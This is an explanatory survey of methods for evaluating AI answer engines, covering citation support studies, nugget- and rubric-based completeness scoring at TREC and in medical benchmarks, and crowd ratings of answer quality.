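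If unsupported statements were spread randomly across responses, a response with six statements, about the average for GPT-4 with search, would be fully supported only 11% of the time. The actual share was about five times higher, so the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of the responses. One reason is that the system gave no sources in more than 20% of responses, even though the prompt asked for them. Another is that support varied by type of question, with close to 80% of responses to the Mayo Clinic questions fully supported, compared with around 30% for the Reddit questions.

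Three doctors checked GPT-4's judgements on 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4's judgements matched the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, while any two doctors agreed with each other 85.2% of the time on average. Doctors also reviewed 110 statement-source pairs from GPT-4 with search that the GPT-4 judge had labelled unsupported, and confirmed 105 of those labels. The second check is more useful for the main result because it directly tests the "unsupported" labels.

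Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, asked answer engines and deep research agents 303 questions, with results as of 27 August 2025. A little over half were debate questions, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology had contributed the rest. A model judge, GPT-5 by default, compared every statement with every listed source. The share of citations that supported their statement ran from 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search to 79.1% for GPT-5 in deep research mode. (The abstract gives the range as 40–80%, which leaves out the lowest results.)

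The share of relevant statements with no support in any listed source varied even more, from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of its results. Its answers averaged about 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or around six citations per answer. Since 58% of its citations were accurate, a typical answer should have had three or four accurate citations, but the 97.5% figure implies fewer than one supported relevant statement. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the two figures could both be right if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant to the question.

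There are other reasons to treat the DeepTRACE percentages as rough. The model judge's support labels correlated with human labels at only 0.62 on 100 test cases, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. The large gap between GPT-5's two modes probably reflects a real difference, but I would give little weight to gaps of a few points.

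The most recent large study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), audited AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. It collected 7,583 overviews from 55,393 trending searches run between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, split the overviews into short claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited. Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0% were unsupported. For 4.1% of all claims, cited pages contradicted the claim or conflicted with each other, and for the other 7.0%, the retrieved text did not address the claim.

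Using separate labels for claims that a source contradicts and claims that it doesn't address is an improvement on the usual three labels, since "no support" in Liu and colleagues' guidelines covers both. One overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, while a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A reader who trusted that overview would come away with a false belief, whereas a claim that the cited pages don't address may still be true.

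Some of the 11.0% unsupported share comes from the method. The researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every contradicted or unaddressed claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecast pages had also often changed by the time the software saved them, which is the main reason only 48% of claims in the climate category passed.

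Two people also checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and, after settling their differences, agreed with 98. But they checked each verdict only against the pages Grok had matched to the claim, so they could have missed evidence on a page Grok had overlooked.

| Study | Answers from | Judge | A statement passes if | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | February–March 2023 | 34 crowd workers | Its own citations fully support the sentence | 51.5% |
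| Wu and colleagues | January 2024 | GPT-4 | Any source in the response supports it | 69.4% (GPT-4 with search) |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | August 2025 | GPT-5 by default | Any listed source supports it | 2.5% to 87.5%, by system |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | The cited pages support it, even in vaguer terms | 89.0% |

The 51.5% from 2023 and the 89.0% from 2026 aren't directly comparable. Answer engines may well have improved, but the studies also differ in almost every other respect. Xu and colleagues judged short claims, which pass more easily than whole sentences. If each sentence held two claims and each claim had an independent 89% chance of support, 79% of sentences would be fully supported. This is still far above 51.5%, so the difference between claims and sentences can't explain the whole gap.

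The rule about which pages count could explain more of the difference. The three later studies gave a sentence credit for evidence on a page cited elsewhere in the answer, but Liu and colleagues did not. The questions also differed. About half of the trending searches were about sport. Google showed an overview for only 13.7% of all the searches, so it could avoid questions for which it had poor evidence, whereas three of the four systems in 2023 answered nearly everything.

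The DeepTRACE results also show how much systems can differ at one time. With the same questions and method, systems in August 2025 differed by 85 points, more than twice the gap between the 2023 and 2026 studies. The choice of system can therefore affect a study's results more than the date of testing. To measure a trend, researchers would have to put the same questions to successive versions of the same systems and keep the guidelines and the judge fixed.

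### Sentences with several claims

Although the splitting can go wrong, dividing sentences into claims gives more detailed results. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a sentence about a genetic form of iron overload gives the rate of related disease as 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women. Their software splits it into two statements, one for each figure. If a page has only the figure for men, the statement about men passes and the other fails, whereas an annotator judging the whole sentence would have to label it partially supported.

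Splitting works well there because the two figures are independent. It works less well when the main point of a sentence is how its parts are connected. One question in the 2024 TREC evaluation was how Taylor Swift's age affected her relationships. An answer stated that her relationship with John Mayer, who was 11 years older, became strained because of the age difference and his reputation as a playboy. The cited passage mentions the age gap and the reputation, but not that either caused any strain. A NIST annotator labelled the sentence as having partial support. Splitting it would have produced two supported background claims and one unsupported causal claim, though only the causal claim answered the question.

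Software that splits answers into claims can also miss facts. Two annotators checked the claims Grok extracted from 100 AI Overviews and found only 24 faulty claims among 1,379, but 273 facts were missing. No one judges a missing fact, so it is left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the support score. If the software tends to miss complicated facts, and complicated facts are less often supported, the reported score will be too high.

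### Which words a citation covers

It is often unclear how much text a citation is meant to cover. Liu and colleagues treat every link as covering the whole sentence it appears in. In their sentence about cups, a page that deals only with glass therefore gets a partial label, even though the link comes right after the word "glass" and the page fully supports that part of the sentence.

Links at the end of a paragraph cause a bigger problem. Suppose an answer has five sentences and a single link at the end, to a page that supports all five. Recall is 20% if a link counts only for the sentence it appears in, but 100% if any source in the answer can support any sentence.

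Wu and colleagues chose the more generous rule because they could not reliably tell which source was meant to support which statement. Some models put a footnote after each statement, and others listed their links at the end. The rule avoids penalising a system for its citation style, but it also hides misplaced citations. A statement passes even if the link beside it leads to the wrong page, as long as another source in the list supports it. The reader would have to open every source to find the right one.

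Annotators can't settle this from the text alone, so they need a rule in the guidelines. A reasonable compromise would be to judge the nearest citation first, then record separately whether another source in the answer supports the statement. Researchers could then report how often any source in the answer supported the statement and how often the nearest citation did, since that is where a reader would expect to find the evidence.

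### How much inference to allow

A source rarely uses the same words as the answer, so annotators have to decide how much inference to allow. Paraphrase and simple arithmetic are easy to accept. For example, a page that gives two people's ages supports a statement about the difference in their ages. For less obvious inferences, guidelines tend to rely on annotators' best judgement.

Xu and colleagues applied a lenient rule, counting claims they labeled "vague" as consistent with their sources. In one example, an AI Overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars. No cited page gave an end time for that year, but one gave 10:30 p.m. for the 2025 ceremony and another gave the show's usual length. The inference is sensible, but under the test at the start of this section, an annotator could fairly object that the pages don't state when the 2026 ceremony would end. Vague claims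 were 4.4% of the total, so counting them as unsupported would raise the unsupported share from 11.0% to 15.4%.

Annotators also have to set aside what they already know. In one case from TREC 2024, an answer stated that Taylor Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after a breakup. The annotator rated this fully supported, although the cited passage didn't mention Styles. Thakur and colleagues suspect that annotators sometimes rely on memory. Asking them to copy out the supporting words, as Liu and colleagues did, is a simple safeguard, because an annotator relying on memory will find nothing to copy.

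Health claims raise a related difficulty. Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in young men, and an answer cites it for the statement that the drug lowers blood pressure in general. Some annotators would accept the statement, and others would object that it goes beyond the trial. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, treats a study's population and design as part of a separate judgement about whether the source is adequate for the user. That separation works when the answer describes the study accurately. When the answer drops a limitation that the source includes, the annotator should treat it as a problem of support, because the broader claim isn't in the source.

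### Long pages

An annotator can confirm full support after finding one good passage, but must read the whole source to be sure there is no support. On a long page, a tired or hurried annotator is therefore more likely to miss evidence than to imagine it, which lowers scores.

Annotators can miss supporting evidence even in short passages, and web pages can be many times longer. Thakur and colleagues found that annotators sometimes chose "no support" when the evidence was in the middle or at the end of a passage of at most about 1,000 characters.

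Liu and colleagues let annotators leave the evidence box empty when the support came from a picture or from the article as a whole. Automated studies mostly work with extracted text, so a chart that supports a statement may not reach the judge. Their software also fails to open some pages. About 15% of the links in the DeepTRACE study returned an error, and the researchers excluded those sources from the calculations that needed the text.

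A second person can easily audit a positive label by reading the few sentences copied from the source. Negative labels come with no such passage, so a study with a limited budget would do well to use its second readings on them, as Wu and colleagues did when they had doctors review the statements that GPT-4 had labeled unsupported.

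## Judging whether an answer is comprehensive

To judge support, annotators compare a statement with a source, both of which they can see. To judge whether an answer is comprehensive, they have to identify what it leaves out, which they can't see in the answer. Annotators who don't know the subject may think a smooth, well-cited answer is complete, while those who know it have to remember what else the answer could have included.

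Even experts have no definitive list of facts to check an answer against. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) consider it practically impossible to determine exactly which facts a response should include. They also warn that omissions in sensitive fields can be as harmful as false statements. For example, an answer might give the correct dose of a drug but leave out a dangerous interaction.

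One shortcut is to count facts. Dejl and colleagues describe an earlier measure that gives an answer full marks once it contains K verified facts, where the researcher chooses K. If K is 10, an answer with eight verified facts scores 80%. But a suitable K is hard to choose, and the score can't show what is missing. Ten verified facts about the James Webb telescope's mirrors would earn full marks as an answer to a question about its discoveries.

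Most studies instead ask annotators either to rate completeness directly or to compare the answer with a checklist that someone wrote beforehand.

### Direct ratings and checklists

*CHASE* (2026), a study of how competition for search rankings changes web content, uses a typical direct scale. A document gets 1 if it fails to address most important aspects of the query, 3 if it "covers the main issue but omits important information", and 5 if it has no important omissions. Each annotator has to decide what counts as important.

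Shah, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *TN-Eval*, tried both methods on the notes that therapists write about their sessions. Five therapists helped design a checklist of what each section of a note should contain, such as the client's main complaint. Nine other therapists assessed notes on 50 sessions. Each session had three notes, one written by a therapist and two by language models. Two therapists independently assessed each note, ticking the checklist items it covered and rating its completeness from 1 to 5.

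The two therapists' ratings barely agreed, typically differing by more than a point and a half on the same note. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.08 for the ratings and 0.52 for the checklist.

The two methods also gave very different results. Notes by the model Mistral Large averaged 4.01 out of 5 in the therapists' ratings, which suggests that little was missing, but they covered only 38.1% of the checklist. The therapists may have overlooked omissions without a list to remind them. The checklist was also demanding, since notes written by therapists covered only 29.5% of it.

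Direct ratings don't always work this badly. In *CHASE*, three annotators rated 60 documents and reached an alpha of 0.72. That figure combines several qualities, so agreement on completeness alone may have been lower, but it is too high to dismiss direct ratings altogether. *Consultation Checklists* (2022), on the other hand, reports much higher agreement on computer-generated medical notes than an earlier study that counted errors, although the two studies used different data and numbers of annotators.

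A checklist improves agreement among annotators partly because its author has already made the hardest decision, which is what the answer should include. The annotators only have to check whether each item is present. If the author left out something essential, the annotators can agree perfectly and still give the wrong score.

### How annotators use nuggets

At TREC, each question has its own checklist, made up of nuggets. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) takes its definition from a 2003 paper by Voorhees. A nugget is a fact for which an annotator can decide, yes or no, whether a response contains it, and a vital nugget is one that a response must contain to be good. In the 2025 evaluation that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, the most manual version of the process had five steps:

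1. NIST's annotators judge documents for relevance and keep every document that is at least "related" to the question.
2. Language models extract short statements from these documents, merge duplicates, and mark each nugget as vital or okay, meaning useful but not essential.
3. The annotators edit the list. They reword unclear nuggets, split those that contain several facts, and change the importance labels where necessary. They also assign each nugget to one of the parts of the question, which TREC calls sub-narratives.
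4. An annotator reads each answer and decides whether it covers each nugget fully, partially or not at all.
5. The organisers calculate the scores.

TREC calls the labels in the fourth step full, partial and no support, the same names it uses for citations. But in this step the annotator compares the answer with the nugget and ignores the sources, so an answer can get credit for a nugget without citing anything.

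The labels give two scores:

- *Strict vital recall* is the number of vital nuggets that the answer fully covers divided by the total number of vital nuggets.
- *Sub-narrative coverage* is the number of sub-narratives with at least one fully covered nugget divided by the total number of sub-narratives.

Upadhyay and colleagues publish an excerpt from the nugget list for the question on sport and society, with labels for one answer:

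| Nugget | Importance | Sub-narrative | Covered by the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial | Vital | Athlete compensation | Fully |
| Events such as the Olympics and World Cup foster national pride | Vital | Cultural influence | Partially |
| Business interests shape athletes' pay, media rights and management structures | Vital | Business influences | Partially |
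| Sports foster social cohesion and community identity | Okay | Societal impact | Fully |
| Major leagues profit most from broadcast deals, sponsorships and merchandise | Okay | Business influences | No |

The answer fully covers one of the three vital nuggets, so strict vital recall on the excerpt is 33%. The five nuggets belong to four sub-narratives. The answer fully covers a nugget in two of them, compensation and societal impact, so sub-narrative coverage is 50%. The full question has nine sub-narratives, so neither figure is the answer's final score.

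Partially covered nuggets get no credit under either measure. If they got half credit, vital recall would be 67%. The score also depends on how annotators divide the nuggets. The nugget on business interests contains three claims, and an answer must include all of them to get credit. Suppose the answer contained two of the three. If the annotators had split the nugget into three vital ones, the same answer would fully cover three of five vital nuggets and score 60%.

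Sub-narrative coverage is more lenient because it requires only one fact about each part of the question and counts an okay nugget as much as a vital one. An answer with a single minor fact about each part would score 100%. However, an answer can score well on strict vital recall by covering the parts with the most vital nuggets in depth and ignoring the others.

### Scores at TREC in 2025 and 2026

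In 2025, NIST's annotators matched nuggets by hand for 20 runs on 22 of the 105 questions. The best run, Kun-Third, scored 0.39 for strict vital recall and 0.70 for sub-narrative coverage. Its answers included something specific about most parts of a typical question but fully covered fewer than two in five of the vital nuggets. The lowest-scoring run scored 0.06 and 0.16 on the same two measures.

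The measures can rank systems differently. The run uema2lab_B4 came third for strict vital recall (0.33) but ninth for sub-narrative coverage (0.55). People were also stricter than a model when matching the same edited nuggets. Kun-Third scored 0.48 for strict vital recall when the model did the matching, and lower when people did.

The 2025 answers could be at most 400 words long, so systems had to leave things out. In 2026, TREC raised the limit to 1,024 words. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest score for vital items in the first batch, which had 17 questions, was 0.892. This is more than twice the best score from 2025, but the two scores can't show how much the systems improved, because the questions and the word limit had changed and the paper describes the 2026 coverage measures as automated.

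Coverage scores can vary widely with the assessment method. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) reports that the team's run scored 0.461 for vital coverage under human nugget assessment but 0.077 under automatic assignment. To interpret a coverage score, readers need to know who wrote the checklist and who matched it to the answers.

### RAGTIME's four phases

In RAGTIME, people chose the nuggets as well as matching them. Systems searched news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian and wrote reports in English. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* divides the assessment into four phases:

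1. Annotators judge the relevance of articles that the systems cited or retrieved. The first time they come across a useful fact, they highlight the passage and write the fact down in English, so that nobody has to read the article again.
2. Annotators decide which broad questions a good report should answer for the reader described in the request. They select the facts that answer these questions and turn them into nuggets, each consisting of a short question and its acceptable answers.
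3. Annotators who know the language of a cited article judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it.
4. Annotators compare every sentence of every report with the nuggets.

The second phase shortens the list. In a trial earlier that year, a language model wrote an average of 146 nugget questions per request from the highlighted passages, without human selection. In the main evaluation, annotators settled on an average of 16. Short reports were limited to 2,000 characters, which allows about 125 characters per nugget with 16 nuggets but only about 14 with 146.

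Writing nuggets as questions helps when sources disagree. Mayfield and colleagues describe two articles with different casualty figures for the same disaster. Either figure might do for a general report on the disaster, but a report on how news services covered it might need to distinguish between them. RAGTIME accepted any one of the listed answers for every nugget, which suits general reports but gives no extra credit to a report that points out the disagreement.

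Human-judged coverage was low, and even the best reports got credit for less than a quarter of the nuggets. The highest coverage in the overview's results table is 0.232, from the run las_ag_round_robin. The overview's text gives the maximum as 0.227, which is the coverage of the run at the top of the table. The table is sorted by F1, which here combines nugget coverage with sentence support.

### Why the RAGTIME scores are so low

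One reason is that RAGTIME credits a nugget only if its sentence passes a strict support rule. A report can lose credit for a correct, important fact because the sentence also cites a weaker article.

This rule can hide large differences in content. In the run with 0.232 coverage, citations supported 31.2% of sentences, compared with 55.0% in the run with 0.227. If each nugget appeared in just one sentence, and these sentences were supported as often as the rest, the first run would have mentioned about 74% of the nuggets and the second about 41%. The real gap could be much smaller, because sentences with nuggets may well have had better support than the rest. Publishing the share of nuggets mentioned alongside the share covered would show whether a system failed to find the information or cited it badly.

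Missing labels probably lowered the scores as well. Annotators were supposed to judge 25,032 pairs of sentences and cited documents, but an error in distributing the work left 7,961 of them unjudged. GPT-5 Mini labelled the missing pairs. The resulting coverage scores correlated almost perfectly with those the organisers got by treating every missing pair as unsupported, so the published scores are probably close to the lowest that the missing labels could have produced.

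Length limits also reduce coverage. Most runs exceeded the character limit, and the organisers cut the excess before scoring, along with any nuggets in it. The short reports from las_ag_round_robin averaged 2,947 characters, so a typical report lost about a third of its text.

The length limit also makes the support rule harder to satisfy. To fit 16 nuggets into 2,000 characters, a system has to put several facts in one sentence, but the more facts a sentence contains, the less likely it is that every cited document supports all of them. One team's short reports averaged about 12 sentences, so with one nugget per sentence they would have missed about a quarter of the list.

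RAGTIME also included reports of up to 10,000 characters, which only a model scored because human judging would have cost too much. With the extra space, the coverage of genaius-question rose from 0.478 to 0.644. The organisers' own run, extractive_rag, averaged about 1,300 characters under both limits and scored 0.498 both times. The comparison suggests that some omissions in short reports came from a lack of space rather than a failure to find the facts.

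### Rubrics written by experts

In medicine, the checklist is often a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians write for a question. It works like a nugget list, except that points usually replace the labels "vital" and "okay". *PanCanBench* (2026), a set of questions about pancreatic cancer, allows up to 10 points per item, depending on its importance, and avoids partial credit. It also requires items to be written in full sentences, so that the grader knows exactly who should do what. For example, "Discuss with oncologist" becomes "The response should recommend that the user discuss this case with an oncologist".

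Some rubrics also subtract points. OpenAI's HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physician-written criteria, gives 7 points for explaining that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Suppose a rubric has two desirable items, worth 7 and 3 points, and a dangerous one worth −8. An answer that includes the 7-point item and the dangerous advice scores −1 out of 10. The same answer would score 50% on a nugget list of the two desirable items, because nugget recall counts only the listed items an answer includes, and harmful advice doesn't lower it.

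In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) applied the HealthBench rubrics to Google's AI Overviews. They submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and had GPT-4.1 decide which criteria each overview met. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but 21.6% for completeness, which covers the steps, caveats and warning signs that physicians expect in a reply to a patient.

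When a rubric gives points for including correct information, an accuracy score mostly measures omissions. The overviews scored 54.2% for accuracy, with missing content accounting for 89% of the lost points and stated errors for 11%. The score therefore doesn't mean that almost half of what the overviews stated was false.

The completeness score partly reflects length, but length is unlikely to explain most of the missing points, because its correlation with the score was only 0.14. The overviews averaged 283 words, and the physicians had written the rubrics for somewhat longer answers, which Agnoli and colleagues think penalised the overviews.

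Experts may not meet such standards themselves. For *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, practising clinicians answered each question in an average of 94 words, whereas models typically write 200 to 500. Shah and colleagues similarly found that models' therapy notes covered more of the therapists' checklist than other therapists' notes did. Rubric writers can list everything that would be useful, including points that someone answering the question would have to leave out. A coverage score of 22% therefore doesn't show that an answer is worse than a doctor's. Researchers would have to score doctors' answers with the same rubric to find out.

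### Who decides what belongs on the list

Two competent people may write quite different lists for the same question. *DoGMaTiQ* compares ten nuggets that people wrote about the Murchison meteorite with a software-generated list. Only two of the ten had a match with the same meaning. Most of the others covered similar topics, such as the meteorite's composition and the age of its material, but different facts, so an answer could do well on one list and badly on the other.

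One reply is that the list only has to contain the most important information. Mayfield and colleagues want the answers to nugget questions to be what a reasonable person would expect in the report, and they accept that a good report may include other things. The description of the reader also narrows the choice of what to list. Another reply is that differences between lists tend to even out over many questions, unless the lists consistently favour one kind of content. That helps when comparing systems, but not when judging whether one particular answer is complete.

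The list also depends on which documents the organisers found. RAGTIME's annotators read articles that the participating systems had cited or retrieved. If every system missed an article, its facts could not become nuggets, and a later system that found the article would get no credit for them.

*Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators prepared questions for NeuCLIR, the TREC evaluation that preceded RAGTIME. They wrote a request, then an example report, and then the questions that a report should answer. They did all this before seeing any system's work, so that it could not influence the first version of the questions. The annotators later revised the questions and added answers from relevant articles and from everything the systems had cited.

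But when annotators start from their own questions, the documents may not answer them all. NeuCLIR requests had about 14 nugget questions each. On average, 3.45 had no answer in the Persian articles, 2.57 had none in the Chinese articles and 0.86 had none in the Russian ones. If the Persian scores included the unanswerable questions, even a perfect report would average only about 75%. Mayfield and colleagues avoid this by requiring the document collection to contain the answer to every nugget. Completeness is then measured relative to the collection, so the score doesn't account for information the collection lacks.

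### Correct information that earns nothing

A fact that isn't on the list of nuggets gets no credit, even if it is correct and important. The NeuCLIR annotators measured how often this happened. When a sentence contained information that matched no nugget, they could label it as crucial to the request, merely on topic, or irrelevant. They didn't know whether the sentence had a citation, so a citation could not influence the label.

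The average report contained 1.89 supported facts in Persian, 1.57 in Chinese and 0.55 in Russian that the annotators considered crucial but had not put on the list. These numbers are substantial for a list of about 14 questions. Annotators can therefore recognise an important fact in a report even if they didn't think of it beforehand.

Lawrie and colleagues reply that such facts carry no penalty. They deliberately let reports include supported information outside the list, because systems and annotators may disagree about what is crucial. This protects the score for sentence support, but coverage can still fall when reports have a length limit, because a system that uses 125 characters on a crucial but unlisted fact has 125 fewer for the facts on the list.

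It would be fairer to add the missing nuggets and score every report again. Annotators would have to reread all the reports, since one judged earlier might contain a fact that nobody was looking for at the time. If the budget doesn't allow this, the organizers can at least publish the number of crucial facts missing from the list, as NeuCLIR's did.

### When more content makes an answer worse

Adding text to an answer can raise its coverage score but never lower it. A reader with a simple question may still prefer three good sentences to a page that mentions everything.

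However, answers don't score higher just for being longer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, with median correlations between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74. But when the researchers compared sets of answers by different writers, those averaging about 520 characters scored almost the same as those averaging about 230, with means of 0.875 and 0.868. This is probably because answers that meet more of the criteria tend to be longer, but extra words that meet no criterion don't raise the score.

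Padding may not raise a coverage score, but it doesn't lower it either. Organisers can limit padding by setting a maximum length or adding a second score. Shah and colleagues measured conciseness as the share of sentences that contribute to a checklist item. Mistral's notes scored 91.5% and the therapists' own notes 75.6%, so Mistral's were more concise as well as more complete by these measures. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly uses the share of sentences that mention a nugget. In RAGTIME, that share was 39% (9,485 of 24,399 sentences). Some of the other sentences may have been padding, but others may have connected the report's points or given correct facts that weren't on the list, so a low share isn't always a fault.

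These additional scores come from the same checklist and have the same limitations. A sentence that explains a difficult term may be the most useful one for a beginner, yet it lowers the conciseness score if no checklist item calls for it. The scores also don't reflect order or emphasis, so an answer gets the same credit for warning about a dangerous side effect in its last line as in its first.

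The 2026 results from Zendel and colleagues suggest that readers who judge without a checklist may value something other than coverage. NIST's annotators compared answers side by side in two batches. In the first, they judged the answers as a whole and preferred the team's run owa-glm5, although it had lower coverage. In the second, they had the nuggets to guide them and preferred sol-research-first, whose reports were about 180 words longer on average. The batches used different questions, so the nuggets may not be the only reason for the change.

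## Rating the answer as a whole

Annotators who judge an answer without a checklist usually use an agreement scale or a pairwise choice. On an agreement scale, they read one answer and mark how much they agree with a statement such as "this answer is helpful". In a pairwise choice, they read two answers to the same question and pick the better one.

A scale gives every answer its own score, so it can show that all the systems in a study are poor. But annotators may bunch their ratings at one end. The answers that Liu and colleagues collected in 2023 averaged 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness, so at least half the ratings must have been 5s. The best and worst systems were only 0.28 points apart. YouChat averaged 4.62, so at least 62% of its ratings must have been 5s, although citations fully supported only 11.1% of its statements.

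Pairwise choice prevents bunching because annotators have to separate the two answers, though some studies allow ties. Researchers then need a model to turn the choices into scores. The usual one, Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a strength *s* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

If A is three times as strong as B, annotators should choose it 75% of the time. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the same strengths on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. These scores measure how consistently annotators prefer an answer, not how much better it is, so A wins every time if everyone finds it even very slightly clearer than B.

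Choices can also form a loop, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. In the climate study by Huebscher and colleagues, the votes on most questions contained loops or contradictions, in some cases because annotators prioritized different qualities. Bradley–Terry cannot represent a loop, so it would give A, B, and C equal strengths.

### Seven questions about each pair

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) tried both methods on answers to questions from TREC 2024. Each of the 65 questions had six answers of about 250 words, all written from the same 20 passages. Three were by hired writers and three by GPT-4o, and each set of three consisted of a bulleted list, an essay and a news article.

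Five crowd workers read each of 1,352 pairs of answers and answered seven questions about the pair, for a total of 47,320 judgements. In a smaller test, workers rated 47 answers one at a time on four-point scales. The table shows agreement between workers as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Which response... | Pairs, all workers | Pairs, weakest workers removed | Scale, weakest workers removed |
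|---|---|---|---|
| better answers the query? | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| is easier to follow? | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| has a more consistent writing style? | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| looks at more aspects of the topic? | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| explains things in more detail? | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| is clearer about how different views fit together? | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| is better overall? | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

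Before the correction, workers agreed most about coverage, probably because a reader can quickly see which answer covers more topics. They agreed least about style.

Removing roughly the weakest quarter of workers raised the average for pairs from 0.19 to 0.41. That gain is partly automatic, because the software rates workers' competence by how well their answers fit with everyone else's, so it mostly removes workers who disagree. Comparing the two methods is fairer, because the scale ratings had the same correction. They still averaged only 0.21.

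On 290 pairs, the workers did not reach a majority on most of the seven questions. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs themselves, and their agreement was barely above chance (0.03). They chose the neutral option more often than the workers did. The question about overall quality had no neutral option, so for pairs like these it recorded weak preferences.

Each judgement cost about six cents, so a label based on five workers cost about 30 cents. The total cost rises quickly with the number of systems, because six answers make 15 pairs and 20 answers make 190. Judging all 190 pairs on one quality would cost about $57 per question, though a study can judge a sample of pairs and use the model to estimate the rest.

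The price is low partly because the work is fast. Workers took an average of 25 minutes to judge 15 pairs, or 100 seconds per pair to read about 500 words and answer seven questions. That is too little time to check sources. Gienapp and colleagues deliberately left out factual correctness and consistency with the sources because both require a close comparison of texts, so an answer could win on all seven questions while misrepresenting every source it cites.

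### What an overall rating picks up

Format clearly affected the crowd's choices. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o's lists averaged 4.9 for overall quality, its essays 4.0 and its news articles 3.6. The model and the available passages were the same each time, so this is close to an experiment on format, though an imperfect one because the lists also cited more documents than the other answers.

GPT-4o's answers scored 4.2 overall, compared with 2.8 for the hired writers' answers. Length can't explain the gap, because both kinds of answer were close to 250 words and the model's were slightly shorter. Workers also found the model's text easier to follow, although a standard readability formula rated it at college or university level and the writers' text at high-school level. The formula measures only word and sentence length, so the workers may have been responding to how well the model organised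 its material.

In the 2023 ratings collected by Liu and colleagues, the four systems ranked in the same order for usefulness and fluency, with YouChat first and Bing Chat last. This makes the two qualities hard to separate. Fluent writing may have raised the usefulness ratings, or the same systems may have been better at both.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human choices between pairs of long answers, which give some idea of what people reward. They scored about 5,000 of the pairs on nine qualities, mostly with software and language models, and fitted a formula to predict which answer people preferred. The weights were 0.59 for coherence, 0.41 for completeness and 0.05 for factuality. All else equal, a one-point lead in coherence would multiply an answer's odds of being preferred by about 1.8, and a one-point lead in factuality by about 1.05.

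The weight for factuality will shrink if the software measures factuality badly, even if readers care about it, so a low weight doesn't show that people are indifferent to facts. The formula also gave relevance a weight of −0.31, which makes little sense on its own and suggests that the nine scores overlap. The formula picked the preferred answer only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

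About 70% of the sample came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where Jahan and colleagues treat a comment as preferred if it was posted later than another but scored higher. Those voters followed no guidelines and may have upvoted some comments for being funny. Still, the result fits an earlier one in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024), which Gienapp and colleagues cite as evidence that single overall judgements tend to neglect factuality and consistency.

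The evidence on length is mixed. Conciseness had a positive weight of 0.17 in Jahan and colleagues' formula, while NIST's annotators in the second batch of 2026 preferred the run with longer reports. Longer answers usually contain more information, so annotators who prefer them may be responding to the content rather than the length. To isolate length, researchers would have to show annotators the same facts in a short and a long version.

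The evidence on confidence and citations comes mostly from watching and interviewing users. In *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025), 21 people with technical expertise used an answer engine and Google while thinking aloud. Sixteen objected to the answers' confident tone, which one participant called the "God Voice". They worried that it would persuade other readers, but nobody measured whether it did.

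One participant admitted to seeing a citation and assuming the source was valid without checking it. The click counts suggest that this is common. Participants opened about one source per query in the answer engines and nearly four in Google. Part of that gap comes from product design, since Google mostly offers links, while an answer engine offers an answer with a handful of sources.

Participants using answer engines opened an average of 0.48 sources when a debate question was worded to fit their own opinion, and 1.72 when it was worded against their opinion. People who like an answer are therefore less likely to discover that its citations are bad, and an annotator rating the answer as a whole may behave the same way. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the citations while annotators rated usefulness. Showing some annotators the links and others the same text without them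 would measure how much the presence of citations alone adds to the rating.

### Usefulness and citation precision

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between a system's usefulness rating and its citation precision, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They conclude that responses that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. The published averages for the four systems give a correlation of −0.955, so the reported figure was almost certainly calculated from four data points, one per system.

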